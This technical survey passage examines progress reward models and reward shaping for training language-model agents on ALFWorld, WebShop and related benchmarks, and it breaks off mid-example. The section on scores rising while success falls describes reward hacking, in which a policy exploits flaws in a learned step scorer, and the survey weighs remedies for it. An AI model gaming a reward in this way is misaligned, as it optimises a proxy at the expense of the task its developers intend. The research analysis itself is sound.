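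The same could happen in WebShop. Suppose a progress model scores a purchase of the right shoe in the wrong size at 0.9. The agent can buy that shoe now or keep looking. If it keeps looking, it has a 30% chance of success, and otherwise it runs out of turns with a score of 0.3. If the final score stays in the total, buying the wrong shoe gives a total of 0.9. Looking further gives an expected total of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.81, because a success earns both the success reward of 1 and a final score of 1. The agent would therefore buy the wrong shoe. It would keep looking if the final potential were set to zero.

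In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a progress score as a potential for robot control. A language model writes the progress function as a short program, and the reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a bonus for success. They cite the invariance theorem, although their formula makes no exception for the final state. Their robots still succeeded almost every time on two hard tasks, while the baselines succeeded less than 15% of the time.

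Some developers keep the final potential on purpose. If it is zero and there is no discounting, the added rewards of any attempt sum to −Φ(s_0), which is the same for all attempts at a task. The simplest form of GRPO compares only the totals of whole attempts, so correct shaping would have no effect on it at all. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, therefore reward an attempt with

R = (1 if it passes) + 0.25 Φ(s_N)

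Their tasks are long command-line jobs, such as rebuilding a damaged data warehouse. A program computes Φ by comparing the agent's files with a hidden correct solution. In one group of eight attempts at such a job, two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one completed the warehouse but never submitted it. The outcome reward was zero for all eight, but their final potentials differed.

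This changes the objective, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A passing attempt earns 1.25, more than any failed one, but a policy that never succeeds can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that always fails with a potential of 0.9 earns 0.225 per attempt, while one that succeeds 17% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.213.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for ALFWorld and WebShop, also gives up invariance, and it trains no progress model. The potential of an observation is the average return of the visits to it within a group of attempts. The method standardises the change in potential at each step among actions that followed the same observation, then adds the result to the advantage. An agent that opens the right cabinet but later fails can therefore receive credit for opening it. If every attempt in the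 group fails, however, all the potentials are zero and this credit disappears, even though the method's weighting formula gives it the most weight in that case.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that developers who use a language model's feedback as a reward should either put it in the potential-based form or justify not doing so. Helping GRPO learn from groups of failed attempts is a reasonable justification, as long as the weight on the final potential stays small.

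### Scores that read the history or change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential that depends only on the state. A progress model for a text agent takes the whole history as input, often including the latest action, and may change during training.

Shaping rewards with a score that depends on the history does not by itself change the best policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that a potential can depend on anything and still leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t doesn't depend on the action at step t. A score of the history before that action meets this condition if the final potential, Φ_N, is zero.

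The protection against loops fails because an agent that walks back to the countertop has a longer history than before, so its score can be higher even though it is in the same place. If an interpolated score rises from 0.33 to 0.92 over 44 steps of pacing with a cold potato, plain differences give the agent a total reward of 0.59 for making no progress. Setting the potential to zero at the end cancels this reward, but possibly too late to affect learning. With γ = λ = 0.95, generalised advantage estimation gives a change 44 steps later a weight of about 0.01, so the correction has little effect on the early steps unless the critic has learned to predict it.

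If the score instead rates the action under consideration, the subtracted term is Φ(s, a), which varies from action to action and can change their ranking. Forbes and colleagues describe an older remedy that adds the potential back when the agent chooses an action. A simpler remedy is to treat an action's score as the potential of the history that the action leads to. The next step then subtracts the score of the previous action, which the agent can no longer change.

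Retraining the model is safe as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one it received on arrival (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*). Suppose the agent reaches the microwave when the model scores this at 0.5, and an update then lowers the score to 0.3. The program must still subtract 0.5 at the next step. If it recomputes the score and subtracts 0.3, the agent ends up with 0.2 too much reward. Developers can avoid this by freezing the model until every attempt in a batch has ended.

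Even then, retraining the progress model has side effects. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing initial Q-values, so each new version of the model can change where the agent explores. A critic trained with the old potential will also be wrong by the difference between the old and new scores until it adjusts to the new potential.

### Choosing actions at test time

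A scorer can also improve an agent without changing its policy. Best-of-N selection at each turn, which Choudhury used with 16 responses, executes only one action per turn, so it works even when actions can't be undone. But the scorer has to rate actions before the agent takes them. A PRM that estimates Q can do this because Q averages over what the agent might see next, whereas a progress model that relies on the resulting observation can't rate opening a drawer, for example, until the agent has opened it.

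Best-of-N over whole attempts avoids this problem. The agent makes N complete attempts, and the scorer picks one using all the observations from each. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, a perfect scorer finds a success among five attempts 92% of the time. This method requires an environment that allows a fresh start for each attempt and in which failed attempts do no harm, unlike a real shop, where the agent would have to buy N products.

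Beam search, which Xi and colleagues used with their AgentPRM, tries several actions from the same point and chooses among the unfinished attempts. The program must therefore be able to copy the environment, or restart it and replay the earlier commands. Xi and colleagues' results in WebShop show that beam search can work well in a simulator. Choudhury considers it impractical for agents because they can't lay out future states in advance, which is true on a live website.

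For a six-turn task, the three methods need very different amounts of interaction:

| Method | Responses the agent writes | Actions the environment executes | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of 8 at each turn | 48 | 6 | nothing special |
| best of 8 whole attempts | 48 | 48 | restarting the task |
| 8×8 beam search | 328 | 328 | copying or replaying an unfinished attempt |

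Beam search also requires more informative scores, because it compares actions from different histories. Suppose one action lowers an attempt's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.65, while another raises a different attempt's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by Q puts the first action ahead, even though it lowered the chance of success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a multiple of the advantage to Q, so that the search also explores steps that raise the chance of success. On mathematics problems, beam search with this scorer was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions at the same compute.

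Interpolated labels can rank attempts of different lengths in the wrong order, but this matters less in beam search because the unfinished attempts in a beam have all taken the same number of steps.

Choosing among candidate responses can't make up for a weak policy. With InversePRM, Choudhury's method that learns from demonstrations, choosing among up to 32 responses raised the starting policy's success rate on ALFWorld from 64.9% to 69.0%, and that of the policy after one round of training from 82.8% to 88.0%. Selection added 4 or 5 points, while the round of training had added 18. Later AgentPRM policies gained less and less from extra candidates. Choudhury attributes this partly to the limited room for improvement and partly to over-optimisation, since more candidates make it more likely that the PRM will score one of them too highly.

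### When the score rises and success falls

The invariance theorem applies only if the agent still receives the true reward. Choudhury's AgentPRM trains the policy without that reward, to produce the responses that the PRM scores highest. It optimizes each response separately, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging an episode, but any error in the PRM becomes part of the objective.

In Choudhury's experiments, training for too long led to reward hacking. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, success on ALFWorld peaked at 82% and then, after 400 training steps, began to fall towards 70%, while the PRM's average score on validation data kept rising.

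Choudhury then trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose together. The PRMs had learned from the same kind of rollouts, so they may have made the same errors, which comparing their scores can't reveal.

Measuring success directly reveals the problem. Choudhury calls this difficult to scale, which is a fair concern for slow environments. In ALFWorld, however, playing 134 games takes only about 1,700 actions, compared with well over 100,000 to collect 10,000 rollouts. A developer can test each checkpoint this way and keep the best.

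### Remedies in Choudhury's experiments

Choudhury gives two causes of reward hacking. The policy can drift away from the behaviour that the PRM learned from, or the PRM can have too few rollouts to generalise. The remedies address one or both of these, or help the agent find better actions in the first place:

| Remedy | Success on ALFWorld | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| penalty for moving away from the previous policy | no separate test | – |
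| retraining the PRM on new rollouts each round | 88.1% after three rounds | 73.9% after one |
| 70,000 rollouts instead of 10,000 | no direct comparison | – |
| adding a reference policy's advantage | 82% | 65% for the reference policy |
| half of the training histories from an expert | 82% | 73.9% |
| a prompt that encourages exploration | 84% | 73.9% |

The penalty was part of the method throughout, so its separate effect is unknown. The evidence for retraining the PRM is stronger. Success levelled off within each round as the policy began to exploit the current PRM, and rose again after a new PRM was trained on the new policy's rollouts. Choudhury reports the decline for 10,000 rollouts but gives no matching curve for 70,000, so the extra data might only delay the decline.

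The reference policy helps when rollouts are scarce. In this test the agent started at about 64%, and training on a PRM from 10,000 rollouts first drove it down to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then replaced the PRM's target with

(1 − α) Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where μ is the reference policy, A^μ is its advantage and α is 0.5. Success now rose steadily for 700 training steps and reached 82%. The comparison isn't equal in data, because Choudhury estimated the reference policy's values from 70,000 of its own rollouts.

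Choudhury calls this reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is optimal. For a given history, A^μ differs from Q^μ only by a constant, so the PRM ranks actions by a mixture of how well they work for the agent and for the reference policy. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.8 for the agent and 0.3 for the reference policy, and action B with probability 0.6 for both. With equal weights, the mixture ranks B higher (0.60 against 0.55), though A is better for the agent. With α = 1, the method becomes a form of imitation learning.

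Setlur and colleagues analysed the same kind of mixture in mathematics. If μ is the agent's own policy, its advantage leads to the same policy updates as the outcome reward alone. A very strong μ can succeed after almost any step, and a very weak one after hardly any, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Choudhury's reference policy, which succeeds 65% of the time, is in the useful range between them.

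The last two remedies in the table leave the PRM and the starting policy unchanged. In the ordinary first round, the agent needed more than 500 training steps before it improved much. Choudhury then drew half of the training histories from an expert's attempts, so that the agent practised more often in promising situations. This doesn't require restoring the environment, because the agent only writes responses to a recorded history and the PRM scores them.

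The other remedy added a few lines to the prompt instructing the agent to form a hypothesis, such as where an object might be, and to act on it. The agent generated its candidate responses with these lines in the prompt but was trained on the original prompt. Both remedies sped up learning. Their leads of 8 and 10 points are about 11 and 14 of the 134 games, but these figures are the peaks of single training runs, so the true gains are probably smaller.

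### Training the policy and the reward model together

Choudhury alternates between training the PRM and training the policy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, update both continually and keep the outcome in the reward. Their reward model is a language model that reads a step, reasons about it, and votes +1 for progress or −1 for an error or no progress. It votes three times on each step, and the step's reward is

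R = outcome + λ × (average vote)

where the outcome is +1 or −1 and λ is 1. The policy's advantage for a step comes from comparing R with the rewards at the same step number in other attempts at the task.

With λ = 1, a step in a successful attempt earns between 0 and 2, and a step in a failed attempt earns between −2 and 0. A step in a failed attempt can therefore never earn more than a step in a successful one, even if the votes are wrong. A PRM used alone lacks this limit on reward hacking.

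The same R also trains the reward model. Each vote's reward is R multiplied by the vote, which is positive when the vote and R have the same sign. For example, if a good step in a failed attempt receives the votes +1, +1 and −1, R is −1 + 1/3, or −0.67. The two positive votes then receive −0.67 each, and the negative vote receives +0.67. At λ = 1, R has the same sign as the outcome unless all three votes oppose it, in which case R is zero. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the outcome, even for useful steps in failed attempts. At λ = 4, R would be 0.33 in this example, because the majority of votes would determine its sign.

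Tests with different values of λ fit this account. Raising λ from 1 to 4 when training the reward model improved its judgement of individual steps from 55.5% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy in predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

The method has a third part, which rewrites tasks that the agent solves too rarely or too often. If the agent nearly always succeeds, for example, a language model might replace the target object with one that is harder to find. The ALFWorld experiments used a 7-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter reward model. A stronger model supplied the reference judgements for step accuracy:

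| Training | Familiar rooms | Unseen rooms | Step accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.0% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| policy only, fixed reward model | 51.1% | 59.3% | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| policy and reward model | 55.6% | 61.8% | 52.4% | 61.1% |
| policy, reward model and tasks | 60.2% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came with the fixed reward model, whose votes on individual steps agreed with the stronger model less than half the time. The outcome term probably accounted for much of that improvement. When the reward model was trained as well, the agent solved about six more of the 140 familiar tasks and three more of the 134 unseen ones. Rewriting tasks added about six and two more, respectively. Success rose with each change, but the gains in unseen rooms are too small to rule out chance.

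On computer-use tasks, Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on the improved reward model's votes alone, and it outperformed one trained on outcomes alone. This suggests that a reward model trained alongside the policy can sometimes replace the outcome reward, at least for a while. The ALFWorld success rates are low by current standards. GiGPO reached 90.8% there in Tan and colleagues' tests, with an agent of the same size and no learned step scorer, though the training set-ups differed.

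## Measuring progress models and their transfer to new environments

Testing a step scorer by training an agent on it is slow, and if the run fails, the training algorithm could also be the cause. Developers therefore also compare the scorer's scores with reference labels on recorded attempts. RewardPrediction, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, does this for text environments. Its labels are interpolated for successful attempts and mostly zero for failed ones, and it measures the disagreement between scores and labels with the EPIC distance.

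### The EPIC distance

Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between a model's scores and the labels. The distance is

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 when the scores rise and fall in exact proportion to the labels (ρ = 1), 0.707 when there is no linear relationship (ρ = 0), and 1 when they move in exactly opposite directions (ρ = −1). Shifting all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the distance. The square root magnifies small disagreements, so a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.10.

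The successful hot-potato trajectory has seven steps, labeled 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83, 1.00 and 1.00. A scorer that ignores the text and divides the step number by seven would give 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71, 0.86 and 1.00. The correlation between these scores and the labels is 0.988, and the distance is 0.077. The small mismatch arises only because the last step is random padding, where the label stays at 1.00.

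Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either. Their version has an extra step before the correlation, which cancels any potential-based shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the expectation reduces to the constant −E[R(S′)], which does not affect a correlation. Shen and colleagues can therefore skip this step.

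Their shortcut assumes that the score is the reward. A developer who uses the score as a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the environment's reward, and the full EPIC distance between the old and new rewards is zero for any Φ, however bad. EPIC measures whether two rewards favor the same behavior, so it can't distinguish a potential that speeds up learning from one that slows it down.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a guarantee. An agent that is optimal for reward B instead of reward A loses at most

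16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

in expected return under A. Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the reward, and K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy makes some transition more often than the comparison data does. If the data lack a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K exists. RewardPrediction contains only expert and random steps, so it may well lack what an agent would do to exploit a flawed scorer. The bound is also very loose. With K = 1, γ = 0.95, a typical reward of 0.5 and a distance of 0.3, it allows a loss of 48, although an agent earning at most 1 per step can't collect more than 20. Whether a distance of 0.3 is good enough is therefore an empirical question.

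### Scoring attempts with no progress

A correlation is undefined when one of the two sequences never changes. Half of RewardPrediction's trajectories are failures, and in ALFWorld, TextWorld and BlocksWorld all their labels are zero. Shen and colleagues write that they average the distance over all trajectories, but do not say how they score trajectories whose labels never change.

The reported results rule out two simple ways of handling flat trajectories. If each one counted as 0.707, no average in these environments could fall below 0.354, yet one scorer averages 0.115 on TextWorld. If flat trajectories were dropped, the scorer that equates time with progress would have a distance near zero, as in the example above, but its reported distance on ALFWorld is 0.532.

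The figures fit better if they computed one correlation over each success and its failed partner together. For the hot-potato pair, this gives the time-based scorer 0.554. Here are the distances for that scorer and three others, calculated both ways:

| Scorer | Success alone | Success and failure together |
|---|---|---|
| time equals progress, in both attempts | 0.077 | 0.554 |
| one third each for taking, heating and placing the potato | 0.110 | 0.089 |
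| ALFWorld's own goal conditions | 0.226 | 0.255 |
| 1 throughout the success, 0 throughout the failure | undefined | 0.288 |

The scorer in the last row only identifies which of the two attempts is the expert's and does not measure progress within either one, yet its distance of 0.288 is close to the best averages on the benchmark. If Shen and colleagues did pool the pairs, much of a good result could come from telling experts from random policies, which is easy when the random agent never touches a potato.

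### Results on the benchmark

These are the average distances, where lower is better:

| Scorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time equals progress | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| critic of Chen and colleagues | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| language-model judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
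| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
| supervised model, trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |

The judge is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model with 20 billion parameters. It reads the goal and the whole history and gives a progress score from 0 to 100. StateFactory uses the same language model. Neither was trained on the benchmark's labels, unlike the supervised model, which is much smaller at 1.5 billion parameters.

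The critic's distance of 0.896 on TextWorld corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6. A critic that had learned nothing useful would have a distance of about 0.707. The critic outputs a cost, which should fall as a plan improves, so the comparison may have used its scores without reversing the sign. If so, the reported 60% lower distance for StateFactory is weak evidence about the critic.

### How StateFactory works

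StateFactory compares a description of the world with a description of the goal. It repeats four operations at every step:

1. The language model reads the latest action and observation and updates a list of objects, each with attributes such as location or temperature. Objects out of sight keep their last known attributes, and a second pass removes entries that don't matter for the task.
2. The language model writes the goal in the same form. After the first step it may only tie a general object to a particular one ("CD" becomes "cd 1") or add a milestone when the task itself prescribes an order.
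3. The program compares every goal object with every object in the current state. It uses a small embedding model, which turns phrases into vectors that lie close together when the meanings are similar.
4. It takes the best match for each goal object and averages these matches.

In symbols, with K goal objects,

score = (1/K) Σ_k max_i [ sim(name_k, name_i) × (average similarity of the required attributes) ]

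In an example with invented similarities, the goal is one hot potato on the dining table. A hot potato in the agent's hand matches the name (1.0) and temperature (1.0) fully but the location poorly (0.4), so it scores 0.70. A hot mug on the dining table matches both attributes, but if its name has a similarity of only 0.3 to "potato", it scores 0.30. The program multiplies the name similarity by the attribute score, so the wrong object scores low even in the right state.

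The scores can still be odd. In one episode from Shen and colleagues, the agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The score rises most, by 0.31, when the agent merely walks back to the desk where the CD is lying. It rises by 0.29 when the agent finds the CD, 0.22 when it switches on the lamp and 0.12 when it picks up the CD.

The judge does better than StateFactory on TextWorld and BlocksWorld. Many TextWorld instructions list the steps in order (lift the keycard, take the knife, put the knife on the board), so the judge can check which ones are complete. BlocksWorld often requires the agent to take a tower apart first. In one puzzle, the label reaches 0.63 before either of the two relations in the goal is true. Comparing the current state with the goal state provides little basis for crediting that dismantling, while a language model can reason backwards from the goal and infer that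 it was necessary.

### What the lead over the judge depends on

Shen and colleagues varied each part of StateFactory in turn. Comparing the goal with raw observations gave an overall distance of 0.57. Filtering the text to relevant sentences lowered this to 0.43, grouping the sentences by object lowered it to 0.35, and separating objects from attributes lowered it to 0.30. On ALFWorld, filtering accounted for nearly all of the reduction (0.49 to 0.31), and grouping by object slightly increased the distance. Structure helped most on BlocksWorld, where grouping the sentences lowered the distance from 0.72 to 0.45.

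Giving the program the expert's final state as the goal reduced the distance only from 0.30 to 0.28, so errors in interpreting the goal account for little of the distance.

The language model matters far more:

| Language model | Judge | StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.349 with reasoning, 0.424 without | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.324 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 0.322 | 0.30 |

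StateFactory beats the judge only in the last row. With Qwen3-14B it does worse than the time-based scorer, presumably because mistakes in the extracted objects carry over from step to step. The distance also depends on the embedding model. Four of the five that Shen and colleagues tried gave distances between 0.30 and 0.33, and the fifth gave 0.45. They chose the best one using results on the benchmark itself, and the judge's 0.322 falls within the range of the other three good ones. The 8% lead over the judge therefore holds for one configuration and is not a general advantage of structured states over asking a language model directly.

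### Ranking actions with StateFactory

To test whether the scores help an agent, Shen and colleagues gave them to ReAct, an agent that writes a short thought before each command. A prompt first narrows the available commands to three, or five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory then projects the result of each candidate and rates it by

score(next state) − score(current state) − penalty for repetition

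and the agent reads these ratings before it decides. Success on ALFWorld rose from 34.3% to 56.0%, which matches 46 and 75 games out of 134. It rose from 85% to 93% on BlocksWorld and from 22.6% to 35.0% on ScienceWorld.

The ALFWorld gain is too large to be chance, but the progress scores may not account for all of it. The prompt used to pick candidates also includes instructions to avoid loops, failed commands and containers already found empty, and the rating includes the penalty for repetition, while plain ReAct has neither. A run with random scores in place of StateFactory's would have separated these effects. Shen and colleagues also did not try the judge or the supervised model as the ranker, so the experiment can't show whether a lower EPIC distance leads to a better agent.

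### Transfer to new environments

A developer with a new environment usually has no labels for it. Shen and colleagues therefore tested each single-environment model in the other four environments as well. Their results are:

| Trained on | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.506 | 0.305 | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.580 |
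| WebShop | 0.707 | 0.624 | 0.242 | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.596 | 0.472 | 0.556 |
| TextWorld | 0.523 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.604 | 0.203 |

Shen and colleagues report that error rises by an average of 138% on new environments. Simple averages of the table's results give between 109% and 132%, depending on whether one averages the distances or the ratios, so they may have weighted the results differently.

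The comparison with the scorer that only counts steps is more informative than the percentage. The trained model does worse than this scorer in 16 of the 20 transfers, and none of the four models trained elsewhere beats it on WebShop. The model trained on WebShop scores 0.707 on ALFWorld and TextWorld, which is the distance for zero correlation. It may have learned only about product pages, and may give every household step nearly the same score. The best transfer is from ALFWorld to TextWorld, which share an engine and a writing style, but transfer in the reverse direction works much less well.

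BlocksWorld is an exception for another reason. The model trained there scores 0.472 on its own puzzles, well behind the judge's 0.363, so its performance had little room to drop in other environments.

Training on several environments at once did not hurt much and sometimes helped. The combined model beat the specialist on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld. But it had seen labels from all five environments, so its 0.282 result does not measure transfer. Shen and colleagues do not report a model trained on four environments and tested on the fifth, which is the case a developer would care about most.

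The failure to transfer may come from how these models trained. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, built a test for agents that call software tools. Each of its 984 cases has a history, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the scorer has to pick the correct one. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B on cases from two sources and tested them on those sources and on two new ones. These are average accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

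| Training | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| imitating the correct choice | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| imitating a larger model's reasoning and the choice | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct choice | 78.2% | 79.0% |

On the new sources, both models trained by imitation did worse than before training, while the one that practiced reasoning towards its own answers did better. The test covers only one small base model, and choosing between two options is easier than scoring progress on a fixed scale. Still, the supervised models in RewardPrediction score without written reasoning, so their poor transfer doesn't show that every trained scorer will fail in a new environment.

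### What the reference labels penalize

The EPIC distance is only as reliable as its labels. RewardPrediction's labels rise evenly along the expert's path, so a scorer that credits progress where the task changes gets a worse distance. On the successful hot-potato trajectory alone, a scorer that credits taking, heating and placing the potato has a distance of 0.110, worse than the 0.077 from counting steps. ALFWorld's goal conditions are the environment's own measure of partial success, and a scorer that reproduced them perfectly would have a distance of 0.226 on that trajectory, or 0.255 with the failed one included. The supervised ALFWorld model averages 0.212. Differences of a few hundredths between good scorers can therefore reflect how closely each one follows the labels' even spacing.

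StateFactory is more exposed to this than the supervised model, because walking to the microwave changes little in its description of the potato. Its 0.285 on ALFWorld may understate how well it tracks the task.

The zeros for failed attempts cause a similar problem. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a model that estimates the probability that a step made progress. The method scored 72 failed ALFWorld attempts from nine task groups in which every attempt failed. Steps that went somewhere new or opened or handled an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the top tenth by credit. An action that has an effect isn't necessarily useful, but RewardPrediction's rule counts any difference in credit between the steps of a failed attempt as an error.

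*World Potential Model* (2026) replaces the elapsed share with the remaining length of the expert plan. In its ALFWorld tests, a model must pick which of two states is further along or place a state among a series of milestones. The tests exclude nearly tied pairs. For ScienceWorld, it uses the environment's own partial score. Apart from the effect of normalization, remaining plan length would treat the lucky and unlucky potato searchers alike once both hold the potato. It still counts every step equally, but the spacing between states matters less when the test is about their order.

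People can also label the steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 attempts at search, tool-use and customer-service tasks. Two experts judged each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing the rest.

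The best of 20 language models matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of attempts. The models' most common mistake was mislabeling neutral steps, usually as helpful. These three-way labels avoid the assumptions of interpolation, but they don't show how much of the task is complete.

The average label can also be misleading. The weakest agent in the collection had a fairly high share of good steps because it gave up on hard tasks before making more mistakes.

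### Whether accurate scorers produce better agents

Predicting outcomes, ranking actions and improving an agent through training are different tests, and a scorer can do well on one and badly on another. Across the models that Fan and colleagues tested, step accuracy and outcome accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Most of that correlation probably reflects general ability, since the models ranged from small open ones to some of the strongest available at the time. Some models with similar outcome accuracy still differed markedly in step accuracy.

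A scorer's benchmark accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well it chooses among candidates. Li and colleagues used various scorers to select among eight candidates on two sets of tool-use tasks. Scorers that were more accurate on the group's benchmark brought larger gains, and those below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without one.

Fan and colleagues had five models each choose among the same eight attempts at GAIA, a set of research questions. The last column shows a two-stage rule, which first keeps the attempts that the model believes succeeded and then compares their steps:

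| Scorer | Step accuracy on GAIA | Success, by share of good steps | Success, two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 48.3% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 53.1% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.2% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.8% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.8% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

A majority vote among the answers, with no scorer, reached 49.1%. Scorers with higher step accuracy tend to choose better answers, but the two DeepSeek versions have almost the same step accuracy and differ by 15 points under the two-stage rule. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so that gap would be only eight questions.

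The evidence on training is thinner. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained two computer-use agents with different rewards and measured success on new tasks. They also tested the judges on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 attempts with human labels for the outcome and every step. F1, which combines precision and recall, measures how well each judge recognized successful attempts:

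| Reward in training | F1 on attempts | Success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Success, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Themis, a model-based judge | 59.8 | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge, a model-based judge | 66.7 | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| SeekJudge | 74.2 | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| the environment's own rule | – | 22.9% | 30.2% |

The most accurate judge, SeekJudge, produced the best agent both times. The other two judges ranked in order of accuracy for one agent and in the reverse order for the other, but the gaps were small enough to be noise. SeekJudge also had the advantage of giving a graded reward, while the other judges only passed or failed an attempt. In the last row, agents trained on the environment's rule did slightly worse on new tasks than those trained on SeekJudge. This is surprising because Wan and colleagues measured success with that same rule, so it agrees with the test by definition.

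Wan and colleagues tested the effect of the step scores in one of the three task domains. Adding them to SeekJudge's graded reward raised success from 33.6% to 38.8%. A pass-or-fail reward from the same judge had reached 35.9%, though, and repeated runs varied by about two points. The reward used only the average step score of each attempt, so the agent could not learn from it which steps were good.

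Two other 2026 comparisons differ on how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of using it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compared only two reward models, training a search agent with each. With the more accurate one, the share of highly rated attempts rose from 19% to 40%, about ten points higher than with the other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which studies chatbots, not agents, found that reward models' scores on its benchmark had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with the results of PPO training. The two older benchmarks it tested did worse. In *PROGRM*'s experiment, an 18-point difference in accuracy between two reward models came with a difference of one solved task.

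An accurate scorer can fail in training because of how the algorithm uses its scores. *PAIR* (2026) predicts whether a step is correct from the agent's internal activations. When these predictions were used directly as rewards in GRPO, they gave a weak signal, because attempts at the same task received similar scores and GRPO learns only from the differences between them. A scorer can therefore look accurate across a benchmark because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, yet give GRPO little to learn from.

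The same reward can also appear to help, hurt or make little difference depending on when training stops. *AttnSR* includes a control on ALFWorld in which the step reward depends only on the step's position. After one epoch, the agent trained with this reward succeeded in 43.4% of games, compared with 36.5% for ordinary PPO. It trailed PPO by about ten percentage points after the second and third epochs, then finished at 92.3% against 91.2%, a lead of three games out of 274.

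An agent's success after training on a learned reward is evidence that the reward works only in that environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed until A is out of reach. Similarly, a WebShop scorer that recognizes the exact product but misjudges near misses would pass every test in which the product is in stock.

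## How agents fare without a learned progress model

Some of the highest success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop come from agents trained without a model to score their steps. Their training assigns credit to individual steps by comparing attempts with one another or by applying hand-written rules for the environment. A progress model is worth training only if it adds something to these methods.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

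Many of these methods build on GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced. Like GRPO, it first compares each attempt's final reward R with the group's average, here over eight attempts from the same starting point. GiGPO then looks for states that occur more than once in the group, in different attempts or within one, and calls them anchor states. For each action taken there, it computes the discounted return, which with a single final reward at step T is

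R_t = γ^(T−t) R

and compares it with the average return at that anchor state. The action's advantage is the sum of the two comparisons:

A = (R − average of the group) + ω (R_t − average at the anchor state)

with ω = 1 and γ = 0.95. One version of the method also divides each difference by its standard deviation. In a successful attempt, R_t depends only on the number of actions left, so it is the exponentially decayed progress label from robotics. GiGPO reads this label off the finished attempt and uses it only to compare actions that faced the same state.

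Suppose three attempts at the hot-potato task reach countertop 3 and see the same bread and potato. The first agent takes the potato and finishes in five actions. The second goes to the fridge, comes back and then does the same. The third leaves for a cabinet and never finishes. With a success reward of 1, the average return at the countertop is 0.59:

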